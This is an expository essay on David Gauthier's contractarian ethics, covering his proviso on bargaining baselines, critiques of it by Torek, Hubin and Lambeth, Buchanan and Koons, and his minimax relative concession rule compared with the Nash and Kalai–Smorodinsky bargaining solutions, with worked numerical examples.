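Gauthier begins with people's own physical and mental powers. If everyone else were absent, a person could still use her own powers but not theirs. Using her own powers in their company does not in itself better her situation compared with being alone, nor does it worsen theirs. If she uses their powers, she gains something she could not have had alone and interferes with their own use of them. Gauthier concludes that people have an exclusive right to their own bodies and minds.

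The proviso also forbids seizing the fruits of another person's labour. Suppose a man cultivates a plot of land to feed himself. Someone else who wanted the plot may now be worse off, but the farmer gains nothing from that person, so Gauthier regards the loss as incidental. If a woman then seizes the crop, she gains from the farmer's work and leaves him with less than he would have had in her absence.

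The farmer's right at this point is weaker than ownership. The woman may take the crop if she gives him full compensation, enough to leave him with no net loss of utility. Suppose the crop is worth 10 to him, counting his effort and the use he had planned for it, but he could sell it for 15 if he had exclusive control. If she takes it, she owes him 10. Gauthier calls the higher figure market compensation, and the proviso does not yet entitle the farmer to it.

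The third step concerns harm that people do to each other. Gauthier imagines people who fish along a river, one of whom dumps waste that kills many of the fish downstream. Suppose either fisherman would catch 10 fish if the other were absent, and the waste cuts the downstream catch to 4. The upstream fisherman has harmed his neighbour, but he still catches 10, as he would if nobody lived downstream. He has not bettered his situation through the harm, so he does not violate the proviso.

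Gauthier accepts this result because he wants to stop people from taking advantage of others, and the polluter gains nothing from his neighbour. Nozick would have made the polluter pay, and many readers would take the result as proof that the proviso is too weak.

His verdict changes once the two men intend to trade. *Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek 1994) explains that the waste reduces the downstream fisherman's catch and so increases his demand for fish caught upstream. With only 4 fish of his own, he might offer twice as much firewood for each extra one. The polluter now profits from the damage, and the proviso forbids it unless he pays full compensation. The downstream fisherman loses 6 fish either way, so he is protected only because the polluter wants to trade with him. Gauthier accepts this too, since he thinks the proviso binds people only insofar as they expect to gain from cooperating.

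Gauthier turns last to exclusive property. Several families use an island in common, and Eve, the head of one family, wants part of it for her family alone. If she can count on keeping the land, she can plan ahead and farm it intensively, so she needs less of it. She also gives up her right to use the rest of the island. If her plot is small enough, the other families can live better than before on what remains, and they can trade with her. Gauthier therefore thinks she can claim the plot without violating the proviso. Anyone who forced it back into common use would destroy these benefits for most of the others, and anyone who seized it would gain at Eve's expense, so in his view both would violate the proviso. Eve now has a right to refuse to sell, and people who want her produce must pay the price she asks.

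Gauthier measures Eve's effect on the other families against how they did when everyone used the whole island in common, not against how they would do if she were absent. Lehning describes the general pattern as one in which people must keep, at each stage, at least what they could expect from the stage before. Gauthier does not require that they start equal. He imagines sixteen Robinson Crusoes, each living off his own island, and says that no outcome could be unjustified. An energetic Crusoe would start bargaining with more than a lazy one, and Gauthier would let him keep the advantage.

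### Do these rights follow?

Torek accepts the proviso for the sake of argument and asks what it implies about property. He finds that people have extensive liberties to use things, but few rights to stop others from interfering.

Gauthier starts with Buchanan's model of the state of nature, in which a scarce good falls from the sky onto two people, each of whom can try to grab what lands on the other. Gauthier thinks each should keep what falls on her. But suppose some of the good bounces off Ann's head and Ben picks it up. If Ann had not been there, it would have landed on the ground, and Ben would have found and used it anyway. He is no better off than he would have been without her, so the proviso does not forbid him to take it.

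The same reasoning undermines the right to a crop. A crop comes partly from labour and partly from soil, water and sunlight, some of which may be scarce. Suppose one farmer has taken the best land, and a second farmer, who could have grown 14 units there, grows 10 on poorer land. On Torek's reading, she may take 4 units from the first farmer's crop without compensating him, because this only restores what she would have had in his absence. If the first farmer is incompetent, she might take his whole crop and still be worse off than if he had never come.

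In a more unusual example from Torek, the second farmer is allergic to corn, but the first farmer's corn contains minerals from the good soil. She seizes it, burns it on her own land to enrich the soil, and grows wheat. She has ruined his harvest, but she has not taken advantage of him, because she is no better off than if she had farmed the good land herself, which would have been much less trouble.

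This could change the bargain between Strong and Weak. Suppose Strong's 20 comes from land on which Weak could have produced 14 instead of 10. If Weak takes 4 from Strong, they start from 16 and 14, and an equal split of the surplus gives them 51 and 49 instead of 55 and 45. But Weak only has a liberty to take the 4, and Strong is equally free to resist, because the proviso doesn't oblige Strong to let Weak take it. Who gets the 4 may depend on who is better at taking and defending, which is what Gauthier wanted to keep out of the starting point.

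Torek's main objection to Eve's property right is that Gauthier confuses two meanings of exclusive use. If it means that other people have a duty to keep off, we cannot ask whether it violates the proviso, because duties, unlike actions, cannot violate a moral principle. If it means only that others in fact keep off, Eve may farm as she likes, but this does not show that they have to continue to keep off. Torek imagines a man he calls Proudhon, who takes some of Eve's produce and pays her full compensation. Eve is no worse off than she would be in his absence. Other families may lose if she farms less as a result, but Proudhon has gained nothing from them, so he has not taken advantage of them either.

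Gauthier can partly answer this objection, because Torek assumes that Proudhon is not taking part in the market. If all the families intend to trade with one another, Gauthier's third step requires Proudhon to compensate anyone on whom he imposes a cost, which could make his raid expensive. But he could still take the produce and pay for it without Eve's consent, so she would not have the exclusive right that Gauthier promised her.

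She might also lose the security that was supposed to make her farm productive. The philosopher James Grunebaum, whose work Torek cites, raises this worry about Gauthier's form of ownership. A rule of exclusive property might still benefit everybody, but that is a reason to agree on it, not evidence that people have the right before they agree. Lehning's proposal to settle rights by a prior agreement then looks more attractive.

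Gauthier later put more weight on agreement when he discussed resources. In *A Society of Individuals* (2016), he considers how an alleged right to resources would fare in a society designed to help its members pursue their own good. He argues that people would choose such a society if they could determine its features in advance, and that the best possible justification for a social practice is that people would have agreed to it beforehand.

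### Trouble with absence

Even when nobody disputes who owns what, it can be hard to say what would happen if someone were absent. Hubin and Lambeth imagine an area with only two slave owners. One is cruel. The other is crueller and would own all the slaves if the first were absent. The less cruel owner lives off his slaves, but they would be worse off without him, so on Gauthier's definition he does not worsen their situation. Hubin and Lambeth conclude that the proviso would permit parasites who protect their hosts from worse parasites.

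One repair would be to assume that everyone else also obeys the proviso. Then, if the first owner were absent, the second would have no slaves either, and the enslaved people would be free. Hubin and Lambeth assume that Gauthier meant the proviso for a world of full compliance, because otherwise it would often forbid justified punishment and would forbid a bounty hunter from bringing in a wrongdoer for a fee. This reading suits the theory of a fair starting point, but it makes the proviso less useful as a guide for people living among others who ignore it.

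In *Bargaining, Justice, and Justification* (1988), James Fishkin finds another gap in the proviso. He imagines two people who take turns giving dinner parties for each other, so that each gets a chance to extort money from an unwitting third guest without violating the proviso. The baseline allows this because, if the party would not have happened without the guest of honour, he can take up to the value of the evening from another guest and leave her no worse off than she would be in his absence.

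It is also unclear how long an absence we should imagine. If the test is what would have happened if a person had never existed, a father could treat his daughter very badly without worsening her situation, because she would not exist without him. If the test is a momentary absence, the proviso forbids a lot of ordinary competition. Someone who beats a rival to a prize leaves the rival worse off than if she had stayed away that day, and may herself gain more than by winning unopposed, because beating a rival improves her reputation. Hubin and Lambeth find neither answer satisfactory.

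Another of their examples tests the right to one's own powers. A doctor has a drug that puts people into an eight-hour trance and leaves them so rested that they need no sleep. At night he makes them work in his laboratory, and they never find out. If experiences are all that count, he has not made them worse off. Gauthier could answer that people prefer not to be used in this way, and that utility depends on preferences, not just on experience.

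But relying on preferences creates other problems. Hubin and Lambeth describe a father who stunts his children's development so that they want nothing except to serve him. Their preferences are well satisfied, so on this measure he does not harm them. In another of Hubin and Lambeth's examples, Ellen takes up bodybuilding partly to spite her former partner, Todd. He hates the idea, but he has left on a spaceship and will never know she did it. By Gauthier's definitions, she gains utility and he loses it, so she violates the proviso by exercising.

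They take this furthest with an example of two farmers in a valley. Old McDonald farms well and Young McDougal farms badly. Each would most like to be the better farmer of the two, would next prefer to have the valley to himself, and would least like to be outdone. McDonald is therefore better off than he would be without McDougal, and McDougal is worse off than he would be without McDonald, so McDonald violates the proviso just by farming well. The proviso itself gives McDougal undeserved bargaining power. If McDonald obeys it and then negotiates, he has to compensate McDougal for permission to farm as well as he can, and he may end up worse off than if McDougal had never arrived.

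Gauthier answers that the proviso applies to people who take no interest in one another's interests. This deals with Ellen and with the farmers. Hubin and Lambeth reply that even people who care only about their own goods have reason to want more wealth and strength than their rivals, since these help them get more. They also doubt that a bargain among such people can justify its terms to people who do care about others' interests. The philosopher Jan Narveson shares their worry about building a bargain on unrealistic assumptions, but he thinks the vast majority of people do not care about their relative position. If he is right, McDonald's case is rare. The slave owners remain a problem either way, because the example works even if neither the owners nor the slaves care about anyone else's interests.

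### No neighbour, or no agreement?

Problems also arise when there isn't enough for everyone. In a variation on one of Gauthier's examples, a strong man and a weak man are stranded on an island that grows 10 units of fruit. The strong man is faster and takes it all. The proviso permits this, because he would have had the same 10 if he were alone, and he could leave some for the weak man only by having less himself.

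Suppose the strong man then gains another 5 by beating the weak man into growing a garden for him. He now has 15, which is more than he would have had alone, and he got the extra by harming the weak man. The proviso forbids this, so if the two later negotiate an end to the beatings, the weak man should not have to give anything up in return. The bargain should start from a situation in which the strong man has the fruit but no forced labour.

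In a variant of this case, the island would have grown 20 units for a single inhabitant, but the presence of a second person has halved the yield. The strong man's baseline is 20. Even with all the fruit and the garden he has only 15, so he is still worse off than if he were alone. The exception therefore seems to let him force the weak man to work, unless he can reduce his loss in a less harmful way. The weak man would lose his protection only because he arrived on the island.

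Gauthier's argument for the weak man's right to his own powers does not apply here. It relies on the claim that people better their situation when they use someone else's powers, but the strong man only recovers part of a loss. Gauthier could keep the right as a separate principle, but then it would no longer come from the proviso. Hubin and Lambeth note the general difficulty that the exception permits freeloading and parasitism whenever the only alternative is a loss to oneself.

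In *Getting the Baseline Right* (2016), Paul Viminitz agrees with other contractarians that it would be irrational to comply with a division that makes one worse off. He measures "worse off" against what would happen if the parties failed to agree, and thinks it is a mistake to compare an agreement with a world in which they never met. He says the difference is often a matter of life and death.

Suppose each of two castaways would have 10 if he were alone. If they cooperate, they can produce 14 in total, but if they fight, each will have 3. No division of 14 can give both of them 10, so at least one must end up worse off than if they had never met. If that were a good reason to refuse to cooperate, they would fight. Cooperation produces 8 more than the 6 they would have in total without an agreement, and an equal split of this surplus leaves each with 7.

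This example is less of a problem for Gauthier than it first appears. Hubin and Lambeth describe his initial bargaining position as the situation that would exist if the parties had never violated each other's rights. On that reading, comparison with the other party's absence determines which actions are permitted, and the bargain starts from what the parties would have if they had acted only in permitted ways. Strong and Weak would still start with 20 and 10. On a crowded island, neither man can get his 10 without leaving the other short, so the exception allows both to compete for the fruit, and they could start from the results of that competition. They would then have a surplus to share. But the faster or stronger man would start with more, so the proviso gives the weaker one least protection where resources are scarcest.

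Viminitz's baseline has the opposite fault. It works on the crowded island, but where there is enough for both, it starts from whatever the stronger party would take. Strong and Weak would start from 30 and 2, and Weak would have to compensate Strong for ending the raids. Gauthier made the same complaint about Buchanan, arguing that keeping such a bargain would be irrational. It would let the predator go on profiting from the raids after they had stopped, and would encourage others to raid before they negotiate. Torek is willing to grant this, but points out that even if rational people refuse to bargain from a coercive starting point, it does not follow that they would accept the one Gauthier proposes.

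## Would a purely self-interested bargainer accept the proviso?

Accepting the proviso lowers Strong's payoff by 9, from 64 to 55. If Gauthier cannot give Strong a self-interested reason to accept this loss, the proviso is a moral rule that Gauthier assumed from the start.

### Buchanan's balance of raiding and guarding

Buchanan set out the main alternative in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He wanted to explain how selfish people who might not start as equals could come to have laws and property. In the chapter Econlib publishes online as *Constitutional Contract*, he imagines two people on one island. If they left each other alone, A might put in six units of effort and get ten units of bananas, while B might put in five and get twelve.

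Buchanan thought this peace would not last, because each man can gain by taking some of the other's bananas. Each then has to hide or guard what he has. They shift effort between growing, stealing and guarding until neither can do better by changing the mix on his own. Buchanan called this balance the natural distribution, a term he took from the economist Winston Bush. It is fairly predictable, so both men know what they would have without an agreement.

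Their first contract is a kind of disarmament, in which each agrees to steal and guard less if the other does the same. Neither has to admit that the other owns anything. They might also agree that each keeps whatever he grows. Buchanan thought this likely if both prefer it to fighting, because it is simple and comes easily to mind.

Two neighbours may not both prefer an end to stealing. A skilled thief with poor land may live better by stealing than by farming, especially if his neighbour has scruples about stealing back. He will not agree to stop unless the neighbour first hands over some goods or land. If the two are very unequal, the contract may resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong in return for slightly more than bare subsistence.

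Strong is in the thief's position, so it wants compensation for giving up the raids. A bargain that starts from 30 and 2 provides that compensation. Buchanan accepted that the terms would vary from place to place with people's strengths. He inferred in the next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo* (Econlib), that no ideal general standard exists for judging a community's laws.

### The masters who freed their slaves

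Gauthier replied with a story about masters who live off the work of their slaves. Coercion burdens the masters and makes the slaves miserable, so both groups would gain if the masters freed the slaves and the former slaves went on serving them voluntarily. By Buchanan's standard this is a good bargain. The masters free the slaves and expect the same service as before, but the former slaves no longer have any reason to provide it.

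Suppose, for example, that coercion leaves the masters with 30 and the slaves with 2, while voluntary service would give them 34 and 6 respectively. The slaves would have 10 if they lived by themselves. They agree to serve while they are enslaved because 6 is better than 2, but they leave once they are free because they can get 10 on their own.

Gauthier called this kind of payment an unproductive transfer. The former slaves would give up goods and get in return only relief from a harm the masters had imposed. People may pay for such relief while the harm continues. After it stops, he argued, further payment only preserves the effects of the coercion.

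Buchanan could answer that the masters should have kept their power to coerce the slaves. In his model, two people keep their bargain because each knows that a breach would bring back the fighting. In a large group, each person is tempted to cheat, so they set up the state as an outside enforcer. If the masters can enslave again anyone who stops working, the former slaves will go on serving, because serving gives them 6 and being enslaved again would give them 2.

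The service is then no longer voluntary, and the masters still have to pay for the means of coercion. This is a good reply for Gauthier if those means are expensive. But if the masters can keep a few whips in reserve at almost no cost, they save nearly everything they hoped to save, and the bargain holds.

The story also favours Gauthier because the slaves in it are better off without their masters. If Strong lost the ability to raid tomorrow, Weak, by contrast, would still get 36 from the existing bargain and only 10 by leaving. Weak could reasonably ask for better terms, but it would be foolish to leave if Strong refused. So an unfair bargain can outlast the coercion that shaped it, as long as it also produces something both parties want.

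### The argument for narrow compliance

To show that Weak should refuse 36, Gauthier asked what sort of bargainer it is advantageous to be. He distinguished two kinds of people who keep their agreements. A broadly compliant person will join any arrangement that is better for him than no cooperation. A narrowly compliant person joins only if the terms are at least nearly fair to him. Saar's *Rationality as the Condition of Individual Rights* (2021) identifies narrow compliance as what connects Gauthier's theory of rationality to his theory of rights.

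Most of the argument below follows the reconstruction by Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*.

1. People can choose which terms they are disposed to accept, and others have a reasonable chance of detecting what they have chosen.
2. If Weak will accept anything better than no deal, others do best by offering it almost nothing.
3. If Weak will accept only fair terms, others do best by offering fair terms, because otherwise they lose its cooperation.
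4. Weak therefore does better by demanding fair terms than by accepting anything.
5. Other people are as rational as Weak, so they will also demand fair terms.
6. Terms are fair only if the bargain starts from a position that satisfies the proviso.
7. Rational people who want to cooperate with one another will therefore respect the proviso.

The danger of exploitation gives Weak a reason to refuse anything below some minimum, but it does not show that the minimum should be a fair share. If Strong believed that Weak would refuse anything below 60, Weak would do better with that minimum than with 45. Gauthier answers that Strong can reason in the same way, and if both demand more than their fair shares, they will not agree. This shows that the parties' demands have to be compatible, but demands of 64 and 36 are just as compatible as demands of 55 and 45.

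Binmore would stop the argument earlier, because he doubts that people can commit themselves to refusing. In his example, Adam makes Eve one final offer, worth slightly more to her than no deal. A rational Eve accepts, since refusing would leave her worse off. Announcing beforehand that she would refuse doesn't change this, because announcing a commitment is not the same as making one. Real people sometimes turn down insulting offers of money. On Binmore's account, they would rather have nothing than accept the insult, so the offer was never worth more to them than no deal.

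Binmore's work also casts doubt on the claim that people who will accept any offer get almost nothing. The claim is true if Adam can make a single final offer. But in Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, Eve gets about half the surplus without any commitment to fairness, provided she is as patient as Adam. This result is somewhat encouraging for Weak, but it does not support the proviso. If Strong goes on raiding during the talks, the impasse point is 30 for Strong and 2 for Weak, and Weak gets 36.

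### When does refusing pay?

Suppose that Weak can commit itself after all. It gets 2 without a deal, and Strong offers it 10. If Weak refuses, Strong either raises the offer to 45 or breaks off the talks. Let q be the probability that Strong raises it. On average, refusing gives Weak

45q + 2(1 − q)

which is more than 10 only if q is more than 8/43, or about 19%. Weak needs a better chance of success as the first offer rises, because it has more to lose.

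| Strong's first offer | Chance of getting 45 that makes refusal worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 42% |
| 30 | 65% |
| 36 | 79% |
| 40 | 88% |

Refusing often makes sense when the offer is insulting, but seldom when it is only somewhat unfair. This is awkward for Gauthier, because Buchanan's starting point leads to an offer of 36, which Weak should refuse only with nearly a four-in-five chance of success.

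Weak has more reason to refuse if the parties will deal with each other many times, since one refusal may improve many later offers. If Weak refuses an offer of 10, it loses 8, but each later deal at 45 instead of 10 gains it 35, so one fair deal more than makes up for four refusals. If the offers are 36, Weak loses 34 with each refusal and gains only 9 from each fair deal, so it needs four fair deals to make up for one refusal.

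### Letting other people do the refusing

In a large society, one person's refusals may hardly affect the offers they get later. The philosophers Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman used this point against Gauthier in 1987, and Koons sets out their objection in detail.

The argument begins with a society in which almost everyone accepts any deal that benefits them. Some people will then find that they gain by insisting on most of the benefit. These greedy people can't deal with one another, so their number stops rising when too few people are left who will accept their terms. Anyone who starts to insist on fair terms loses the chance to deal with the greedy and has almost no effect on how many of them there are. The unfair bargains are therefore stable, and it is rational to accept them.

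If nearly everyone insists on fair terms, an individual can gain by relaxing that demand, because he can then also deal with the few greedy people while other people's refusals keep greed rare. If enough people do this, greed becomes advantageous again.

Koons illustrates the problem with a three-person game in which each player can be greedy, narrowly compliant or broadly compliant. Fair cooperation among all three is worth 5 to each. The table shows how one player's payoff depends on their own disposition and those of the other two.

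| The other two | If greedy | If narrow | If broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both greedy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One greedy, one narrow | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| One greedy, one broad | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Both narrow | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| One narrow, one broad | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Both broad | 6 | 5 | 5 |

A broadly compliant person never does worse than a narrowly compliant one, and does better by 1 whenever anyone else is greedy. Three narrowly compliant people could stay that way, but if one of them sees even a slight chance that another will turn greedy, he should switch to broad compliance.

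Koons's remedy is a stricter disposition, similar to one the philosopher Peter Danielson had proposed. People who have it refuse unfair terms and refuse to cooperate with anyone who lacks it. If the other two people in the game have this disposition, someone who switches to broad compliance sees their payoff fall from 5 to 0, so a fair society can now last.

An unfair society can also last. With two greedy people and one broadly compliant person, the payoffs are 4, 4 and 1, and the compliant person would get 0 if they alone adopted the stricter rule. Koons's remedy gives people a reason to keep demanding fair terms where enough others already do, but it gives no one a reason to be first. It also requires people to know a lot about strangers. They would have to check whether a trader buys from people who buy from cheats, when it is already hard to find out whether the trader is honest.

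### Whose standard of fairness?

The stricter rule would work with many standards of fairness. Koons therefore treats the choice of a standard as a coordination problem. In his simplest example, one standard gives two people 3 and 2, and the other gives them 2 and 3. If they insist on different standards, both get nothing. Each prefers his own standard but would rather follow the other's than get nothing.

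Koons expects people to settle such conflicts by choosing whatever stands out, which is often what they have done before. He borrows the philosopher David Hume's example of rowers who keep to the stroke they have fallen into. A society may hold on to its idea of fairness in the same way, however arbitrary it looks from outside. If Strong and Weak have long treated 64 and 36 as the fair split, narrow compliance will lead both to insist on it.

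Gauthier can argue that the proviso is preferable because Buchanan's starting point encourages predation. In Koons's version of the argument, two people get 3 each if neither preys on the other. If predation improves a person's starting point, someone who preys on a peaceful neighbour gets 4 and leaves the neighbour with 1. Both therefore prey, and both end up with 2. Under the proviso, predation brings no bargaining advantage, so both refrain and get 3. Since both prefer this result, both should accept the proviso.

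Koons finds a gap in this argument. The parties could bargain from what each would get in a hypothetical fight, based on their natural strengths and weaknesses and ignoring any weapons or walls they had actually acquired. Real raids would not improve anyone's starting point, so nobody would have a reason to carry them out. But the naturally strong would still start ahead. Strong could agree that raiding is wasteful, promise never to do it, and still insist on starting from 30 and 2.

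This seriously weakens Gauthier's case. He showed that rational people have a reason to avoid the losses that predation causes, but they can do this without giving up the advantage of being good at predation. In practice they might find it hard to agree on who would have won a fight that never happened, and each would have a reason to exaggerate. But the proviso has a similar problem, because it requires them to agree on how each would have lived without the other.

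Joining forces may help the weak more. Koons imagines one strong but unproductive person and two weak but productive ones. A bargain that starts from predation would give the strong person 3 and each of the others 1. But the weak pair could get 2 each by confining the strong person and working together. If they negotiate as a unit, they can insist on the proviso, which gives them 3 each and the strong person 2.

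Koons takes this to show that nobody can claim so much that the others would do better by excluding that person, but he does not think it justifies the proviso. He argues that in a large society this limit brings each person's share close to what that person adds to the total, and the starting point matters much less. But majorities can use the same method against minorities. In another of his examples, three people would get 2 each if they bargained as individuals. If two of them form a bloc first, they get 3 each and the third gets 1.5. Weak cannot use the method because it has nobody to join forces with.

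### Committing before the bargain

Another defence of the proviso is that rational people would commit to it before bargaining. Suppose Weak commits to refusing any bargain that starts from raiding. If Strong believes this, it will accept 55, because otherwise it gets only 30. But Strong could commit to refusing anything less than 64. Weak would then accept 36, because otherwise it gets only 2. If both commit, neither gets any of the surplus. The ability to commit therefore does not explain why Weak's commitment should prevail over Strong's.

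Gauthier needs some earlier point of view from which both parties would choose the proviso. If Strong already knows at that point that it is strong, it has no obvious reason to give up 9. If it doesn't know, it might well choose the proviso, but it would then need a reason to keep to that choice after finding out. The bargain over moral rules is itself hypothetical, so Gauthier would be asking people to honour one imaginary commitment because of another, and each needs its own justification. Most people would promise to hop to work for a year if paid enough, but this gives them no reason to hop when nobody has made the offer.

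Gauthier described a point of view, which he called the Archimedean point, from which a person would choose the proviso. As Lehning recounts, the ideal actor at this point wants to do as well as she can for herself but does not know which person in society she is. She chooses the proviso because it prevents people from benefiting themselves by making others worse off, while leaving them otherwise free to pursue their interests.

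This is a reasonable argument that the proviso is impartial, but it doesn't give Strong a self-interested reason to accept the proviso, because Strong knows which bargainer it is. Gauthier meant the Archimedean point to confirm a principle he thought actual bargainers would already accept, so he can't use it to fill a gap in the argument about actual bargainers.

### Is equal rationality a moral premise?

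Gauthier relied heavily on the idea that the parties are equally rational. He wrote that "morals arise in and from the rational agreement of equals". Lehning objects that Gauthier treats morality, impartiality, justice and not taking advantage as the same thing. This can make a proof that people should not take advantage of one another seem to establish the rest without further argument.

Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, objects more broadly that Gauthier's "fully rational" people pursue mutual advantage instead of individual benefit, which in her reading amounts to giving them equal bargaining power. Gauthier defined morality as impartial constraints on the pursuit of self-interest. Since his account of full rationality already contains such constraints, she concludes that he assumed his moral standards instead of deriving them. Binmore is similarly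 suspicious of the starting point. He can see why Gauthier wants his criteria, but finds that the arguments for them have an "ad hoc flavor".

Gauthier could reply that equal rationality only means that both parties reason equally well, which is not a moral assumption. But then it does not equalize their bargaining power. Two perfect reasoners, one with an army and one without, would agree that the one with the army can get 30 by raiding and leave the other with 2. Equal rationality supports the proviso only if it means that neither party may use such an advantage, which is what Gauthier was trying to prove.

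Gauthier's own treatment of harder cases also limits the argument. Suppose that Strong and Weak could produce only 45 together, instead of 100. If they started from 20 and 10, as the proviso requires, an equal split of the surplus would give them 27.5 and 17.5. Strong would rather go on raiding and keep its 30. If Weak insists on the proviso, it gets 2, but a bargain that starts from 30 and 2 would give Strong 36.5 and Weak 8.5. Gauthier accepted that Weak should take an unfair deal in such a case. He called this acquiescence, to distinguish it from willing compliance with fair terms. The distinction may matter to Weak, which has no reason to keep the deal once it can safely break it, but Strong can take its 36.5 and make sure that Weak is never able to break the deal safely.

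Gauthier also admitted that people with better technology can often violate the proviso and get others to acquiesce. He regarded better technology as a kind of superior rationality, because it helps people achieve their ends, and he said that his case for the proviso assumes equal rationality. If Strong's 30 comes from better weapons, Gauthier's argument gives it no reason to settle for 55.

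## How does minimax relative concession divide the gains?

The proviso sets only the starting point of a bargain. Gauthier also needed a rule for dividing the cooperative surplus, and he proposed minimax relative concession in *Morals by Agreement*. The rule compares what each party gives up with the most that party could have gained.

### Claims and concessions

Gauthier described bargaining as a two-stage process. Each party first claims the most it could get without pushing anyone else below their starting point. Nobody may claim a share of gains they did not help to produce, because the others would rather exclude such a person than give them a share. The claims usually add up to more than the parties can have, so the parties then make concessions until they reach a feasible outcome.

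To compare the concessions, Gauthier expressed each as a fraction of the party's total possible gain:

relative concession = (claim − outcome) / (claim − starting point)

All three terms are the party's own utilities. The fraction is 0 if the party gets everything it claimed and 1 if it gets nothing beyond its starting point. It stays the same if we change the zero or the unit of the party's utility scale, so nobody has to work out which party cares more about the result.

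The parties should choose the outcome whose largest relative concession is as small as possible. If one agreement requires concessions of 30% and 60%, and another requires 45% and 50%, they should choose the second, because its largest concession is 50% rather than 60%.

Strong starts with 20 and Weak with 10, so Strong can claim at most 90 of the 100 they produce, and Weak at most 80. If Strong gets 55 and Weak gets 45, each gives up 35 of a possible gain of 70, a concession of 50%. Any other split would require one of them to concede more than 50%.

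Gauthier also stated the rule in terms of what the parties gain. A party's relative benefit is (outcome − starting point) / (claim − starting point). This fraction and the relative concession add up to 1, so minimizing the largest relative concession also maximizes the smallest relative benefit. He called this version maximin relative benefit and used it to argue that the rational bargain is fair. In his 1979 paper, Gauthier reasoned that one person profits at another's expense only if the other has to accept a smaller relative benefit than anyone need accept, which doesn't happen under his rule.

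The rule does not correct an unfair starting point. Strong and Weak each concede exactly half of their possible gain whether they start from non-interaction, predation or the threat point. By this measure the three bargains are equally fair, even though threats reduce Weak's payoff from 45 to 27.5. Gauthier accepted this, writing in a passage that Uzan-Milofsky quotes that a fair process "would simply transmit the partiality" of the initial position to the outcome. The proviso alone therefore has to keep predation from affecting the result.

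### How the rule differs from Nash's

When the parties can transfer utility one for one, Gauthier's rule and Nash's both split the surplus equally. They can give different results when the rate of exchange varies from one agreement to another. Suppose two partners, Rosa and Sam, both start from 0. If Rosa gets x, the most Sam can get is

y = 100 − x²/100

Rosa and Sam could each get 100 if the other got nothing, so each claims 100. Rosa's first few units barely reduce Sam's gain. Once she has 50, another unit reduces it by 1, and the last units before 100 reduce it by nearly 2 each.

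Rosa and Sam have the same claim and starting point, so they make equal relative concessions when x and y are equal. Solving x = 100 − x²/100 gives about 61.8 for each, a relative concession of 38.2%. If either got more, the other would concede more than 38.2%.

Nash's rule maximizes x × y instead, which gives Rosa 57.7 and Sam 66.7. Rosa's relative concession is then 42.3% and Sam's is 33.3%. Nash's rule favours Sam because, when both have 61.8, giving up 1% of Rosa's payoff raises Sam's by 1.24%. Gauthier's rule does not depend on this rate of trade.

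For two parties, Gauthier's rule gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If one party's relative concession is larger, the two can reduce it by moving to an agreement that is better for that party and worse for the other, so the rule selects the agreement where their concessions are equal. On a graph, a straight line runs from the starting point to the point where both would get their full claims, and the solution is where this line crosses the edge of the set of possible agreements. The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published axioms for this solution in 1975, but Raiffa had proposed it in 1953 as a method for arbitrators.

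Uzan-Milofsky reports that Matthew, one of Braithwaite's two musicians, would play on 56% of the evenings under Gauthier's rule and 93% under Nash's, and she regards Gauthier's result as more egalitarian. But part of the gap comes from the starting point, because the calculation for Gauthier's rule assumes that neither musician plays if they fail to agree, while the one for Nash's assumes that both play at once.

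### Which options should matter?

When there are two parties, Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution both satisfy Nash's first three conditions, but they differ over the fourth, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a new regulation prevents Rosa from getting more than 80. Under Nash's rule nothing changes, because she was only going to get 57.7. Under Gauthier's rule her claim falls from 100 to 80, and the outcome moves from 61.8 each to 55.4 for Rosa and 69.3 for Sam, even though the regulation would still allow her to get 61.8.

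Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this condition with one called monotonicity. Suppose new options appear, but the most each party could get stays the same. If, for any amount Rosa gets, Sam could now get at least as much as before, then Sam should not end up with less.

Nash's rule can violate this condition. Suppose Rosa and Sam discover a new arrangement that would give her 100 and him 60, and they can also draw lots between it and their old options. Nash's rule selects the new arrangement, so Sam's payoff falls from 66.7 to 60 even though his options have improved. Gauthier's rule raises each person's payoff from 61.8 to 72.4.

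An arbitrator would find it hard to explain Nash's result to Sam. Binmore replies that better options do not always improve a party's bargaining position, as in the models of Nash and Rubinstein. He does mention a game, designed by Hervé Moulin, in which rational players reach the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both players name a probability, and whoever names the higher one proposes an agreement. If the other player accepts, a referee holds a lottery that gives them the agreement with that probability and otherwise leaves them where they started. If the other player refuses, that player can make one counterproposal, which carries the same probability. Binmore asks who would have organized such a game, where the referee came from, and what makes the players obey the rules.

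He thinks the independence of irrelevant alternatives has a more natural basis. If Rosa's and Sam's demands are best replies to each other, they remain so when some outcomes that neither demanded disappear. This is a good argument if the aim is to predict what bargainers will do, but monotonicity is more attractive for advising an arbitrator. Gauthier cannot rely on the arbitrator's point of view, because he wanted a rule that self-interested people would reach by bargaining.

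*A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* (Nalebuff 2019) gives Gauthier some support. Nalebuff finds that Nash's axioms give different results depending on whether the parties think of gains over no agreement or of sacrifices from an ideal. Gauthier's rule gives the same result either way, because relative benefit and relative concession add up to 1. Other rules could do this too, but Nalebuff shows that any such rule must choose an agreement between the one that gives equal fractions and the one that makes the sum of the fractions largest. For Rosa and Sam, this range runs from 61.8 each to 50 and 75.

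Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues for the other end of the range. He asks which solutions a group could choose if its preferences met the standard conditions for a rational individual. Neither Nash's solution nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution meets this requirement. Combined with some other standard axioms, the requirement leads to the agreement with the largest sum of fractions, which would give Rosa 50 and Sam 75.

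### Why would rational people agree to it?

Gauthier's main argument for the rule relies on the parties' equal rationality. In the 1979 version, he assumed that any policy rational for one bargainer is rational for all. Rosa and Sam cannot agree unless at least one concedes 38.2% or more. If it were irrational for Rosa to concede that much, it would be irrational for Sam too, and they would lose the whole surplus. Since it is rational for them to agree, it must be rational to concede 38.2%. It can't be rational to concede more, because they can agree without it.

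This argument depends on measuring concessions in Gauthier's way. If we instead measured them by how far each party falls short of its payoff under Nash's solution, Rosa and Sam could agree without either conceding anything, and the same reasoning would lead them to payoffs of 57.7 and 66.7.

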